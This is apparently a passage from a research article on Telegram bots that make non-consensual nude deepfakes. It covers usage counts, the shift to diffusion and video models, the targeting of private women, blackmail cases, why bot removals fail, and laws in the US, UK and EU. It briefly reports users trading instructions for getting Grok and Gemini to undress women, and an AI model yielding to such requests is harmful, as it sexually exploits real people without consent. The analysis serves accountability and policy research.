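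In October 2024 Wired published a review of at least 50 bots that claimed to make explicit pictures or videos of people. The bots' displayed monthly user counts totaled more than 4 million. Malwarebytes' *“Nudify” deepfake bots remove clothes from victims in minutes* (2024) cautions that there is no sure way to tell how many different people this represents. Wired looked only at English-language bots (Deccan Herald, 2024), so it would have missed services like P's, whose users mostly spoke Russian.

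In Wired's article, Ajder called the 2020 bot a "watershed". That fits the order of events, but it doesn't show that later operators copied the bot. They could have copied the nudify websites or each other.

Telegram deleted 75 bots and channels after Wired asked about them, and operators promised replacements. In 2025, 404 Media's *100,000 People Are Using a Telegram Bot That Makes AI Cumshot Videos* reported that a bot that made one kind of short sexual video from a photo had gained 115,016 users in a few weeks. Telegram asked for the bot's name, and removed it, only after the article appeared. The company could evidently remove a bot once somebody pointed it out, but it had not acted on this one unprompted, despite its many users.

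In January 2026 Wired counted 1.4 million accounts on 39 bots. The same month, in an article about fake nudes, the Guardian reported that Telegram had removed 952,000 items in 2025. That figure is almost certainly the number of groups and channels blocked for child sexual abuse material, not a count of deepfakes, since *Telegram blocked over 44 million groups and channels in 2025* (Hüseynzadə, 2026) gives the number blocked for that reason as 952,318. Telegram's running totals for 2026 don't list nudify bots or deepfakes of adults separately, so they don't show how many of either the company removes.

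AI Forensics, a European non-profit that studies algorithms, collected nearly 2.8 million messages from 16 Italian and Spanish groups and channels between December 2025 and February 2026. The word "bot" appears 16,232 times in them, according to its report *Harassment As Infrastructure*, but that count also includes mentions of bots for hacking, spying on phones and finding women's personal details. Users in the Italian groups, which supplied nearly all the messages, often reposted the same text. The Italian and Spanish verbs for "undress" appeared in only 777 messages, but AI Forensics still judged nudify bots to be the most sought-after service on offer. One advert promised affiliates 40% of the revenue from a bot that turned photos into pornography.

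In September 2026, the Danish group Digitalt Ansvar identified 36 bots that could make nude images and videos of real people without their consent (Martinsen, 2026, *Advarer mod nøgenbilleder på Telegram*).

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2020 | 104,852 | Fake nudes in two public channels |
| October 2024 | Over 4 million | Monthly users displayed by at least 50 bots, added together |
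| January 2026 | 1.4 million | Accounts on 39 bots |
| September 2026 | 36 | Bots that Digitalt Ansvar identified |

The counts in the middle column can't be joined into one series, because they measure different things (images, accounts and monthly users) and each reviewer looked at a different set of bots. They therefore don't show that use of the bots rose nearly fortyfold and then fell by two thirds. They do support the narrower claim that people who went looking kept finding dozens of bots, including after Telegram's mass deletion of 2024.

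### Newer image generators, then video

DeepNude used a GAN that had learned one task, replacing clothes with an invented body. Most newer image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. They make a new picture by starting with noise and removing it in many small steps, usually guided by a written description. Because the description can vary, one model can place a person in many scenes. The bots that CIR reviewed offered menus of such options at different prices, and some turned a photo into a video.

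The best figures on the software come from the message board 4chan. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to estimate which model had made each item. They attributed more than 42% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and about two thirds of the videos to a model called Wan. Both are open models, which anyone can download and run without the safeguards of a commercial service. Videos made up 34% of the items, and most lasted between five and eight seconds.

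Video makes the bots' remote computing more valuable to users. Cui and colleagues report that generating a clip through one commercial interface costs about 17 times as much as generating a still image. Running a video model at home takes about three times as much graphics memory as running an image model. As with P's bot, users don't need their own hardware and have to supply only one ordinary photo.

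The services also still focus on women. Every product CIR reviewed advertised female bodies, and the options that accepted photos of men often still made a woman the sexual subject. Alberto's explanation, that pictures of women were easier to find, is much weaker for services that can use general-purpose image models, so the focus on women now looks like a response to customer demand.

### Private women as targets

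Sensity relied heavily on an unchecked poll for its finding that the bot's users mostly wanted fakes of private women. The 4chan study is a useful test of that finding because it examined what people asked for and what they made. In that study, 55.78% of the items showed people who were not celebrities.

The 55.78% is a share of pictures and videos, so a woman who appeared in 30 of them counts 30 times. The most prolific user made 780 items. Cui and colleagues used an AI system to classify the targets, and it classified 88 of 100 test images correctly. If all its errors were in the same direction, the true share could be as low as 44% or as high as 68%. They also counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity, and a narrower definition would raise the share of private targets.

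The requests on 4chan are closer to what Sensity's poll measured. Requests for fakes of non-celebrities outnumbered those for celebrities by nearly three to one, so they made up a little under 75% of the total, compared with 70% in Sensity's poll. The two groups used different sites and the categories were defined differently, so the similarity may be coincidence. But AI Forensics also found that ordinary women and girls were the main targets in the Italian and Spanish groups, where much of the material was real rather than synthetic. The 70% figure is still weak, but these findings support Sensity's broader claim about what users wanted.

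The blackmail that Sensity feared has also happened since. In 2023, more than 20 schoolgirls in Almendralejo, Spain, received fake sexual images of themselves made from their social media photos, and some then faced blackmail. A youth court later convicted 15 minors over the images. In late 2025, someone tried to extort money from a British secondary school with AI-generated images of its pupils. The Internet Watch Foundation classed 150 of those images as child sexual abuse material. Jarvis describes both cases but does not trace the images to a Telegram bot.

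### Why removing single bots fails

Deleting P's account in 2020 would at least have forced P to find the users again. Many operators now avoid that problem by directing users to a permanent website, which links to a replacement when a bot disappears. The program, credit balances and payment arrangements can all be kept outside Telegram, so a customer may lose only the old link.

Referral rewards also help replacement bots spread, because users who post links in public groups to earn credits have the same reason to promote the new bot. AI Forensics found many links that looked like ordinary web addresses but led back to Telegram, often to nudify bots. It also saw Telegram close several of the groups, which reopened under the same names a few hours later.

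CIR found bots with consecutive numbers in their names, which Jarvis took as a sign of how many earlier bots Telegram had removed. The numbers may overstate the removals, since an operator can also run several bots at once. Jarvis also suggests that some bots are only resellers, which take the payment and pass the photo to a larger service. Shared menus, prices and error messages suggest this too, much as the identical interfaces on VK did in 2020, but they don't prove it. If Jarvis is right, the larger service can keep operating after Telegram deletes a reseller's bot.

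There are also many bots to check. *A Large-Scale Study of Telegram Bots* (Tsuchiya, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found 32,000 of all kinds, most of them unrelated to abuse. But most of the adult-content bots offered deepfakes, undressing or face swaps, according to a passage quoted in *Where Privacy Shields Predators*, an article by the campaign group NCOSE.

Jarvis still considers removals necessary, but recommends combining them with action against things that take longer to rebuild, such as the websites, referral posts and payment routes. Payment looks like the most promising target for Telegram. Its rules require bots that sell digital goods to use Stars, the app's own currency, so the company already has some control over how operators get paid. Some bots also accept cryptocurrency, which would make them harder to cut off. Many of the websites were blocked in Britain, but their bots stayed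 available in the app, and CIR got around the block every time it tried a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country.

Removing a bot probably deters casual users most, since they may not bother to look for a replacement. The free credits are meant to attract these same users. Neither CIR nor AI Forensics measured how many users an operator loses when a bot disappears, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

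Removing nudify bots from Telegram would still leave many other ways to make fake nudes. The analysis company Graphika estimated that 24 million people visited undressing websites in September 2023 (Fortune, 2023). *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025) valued the nudify business at up to $36 million a year. People also began using general-purpose chatbots. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that, around the turn of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. In November 2026, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) described a network of more than 400 apps and websites. The apps looked like innocent tools in Apple's and Google's stores but revealed a nudify tool once installed. AI Forensics also saw Telegram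 users trading instructions for getting Grok and Google's Gemini to undress women.

### The law since 2020

The Take It Down Act became federal law in the United States on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a computer-made fake. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid report. The Act does not punish someone who makes a fake of an adult and keeps it, and it does not ban nudify tools. Some state laws go further. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws and noted that several punish the "creation" of a fake without making clear who counts as its creator. With a Telegram bot, the creator could be the user who sent the photo, the operator or the company that trained the model.

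England and Wales have closed most of the gap that Pattinson and Basu described. Sharing a fake intimate image without consent has been an offence since January 2024, and the prosecution no longer has to prove that the sender wanted to cause distress. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it an offence to make such an image of an adult, even if the image is never shared, or to ask someone else to make one. These offences came into force in early 2026.

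British rules for platforms are less well suited to the bots. On 21 April, the regulator Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation of Telegram under the Online Safety Act, but the investigation concerns child sexual abuse material. Ofcom has also recommended that some services check uploads against digital fingerprints of known intimate images. This can stop people from reposting a fake that has already been reported, but a new picture from a bot has no fingerprint on file.

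A 2024 European Union directive on violence against women gives member states until 14 June 2027 to criminalise making sexual deepfakes and then sharing them with the public, where this is likely to cause serious harm. It does not require them to punish someone who makes a fake but never publishes it.

Action against toolmakers has come later. The British government announced in December 2025 that it would ban nudify tools, and Euronews (2026) reported in April that members of the European Parliament had backed a ban on AI systems that "nudify" images. Neither ban was in force in April 2026, so whether offering such a bot is itself illegal today depends on whether either has since taken effect.

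Telegram has faced less pressure from the EU. By March 2026 the European Commission had not investigated it under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. In April 2026 more than 80 organisations and experts asked the Commission to investigate, according to AI Forensics' *Networks of Abuse, No Accountability* (2026). AI Forensics also wants the Commission to put Telegram under the stricter rules for very large platforms, which apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

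If the 2020 bot were running under today's laws, an American who posted one of its fakes could face federal charges, and so could P for any images the bot published in its daily gallery. A user in London could be prosecuted just for asking the bot to make one. The British and European bans are meant to stop people from supplying such tools, which was P's main business. In the United States, Telegram would have to remove an image once the woman reported it, but most of the bot's targets probably never knew about the images, and removing one would leave the bot running. Most of the bot's users were probably in Russia or other former Soviet countries, where these laws would have been of little use against them.
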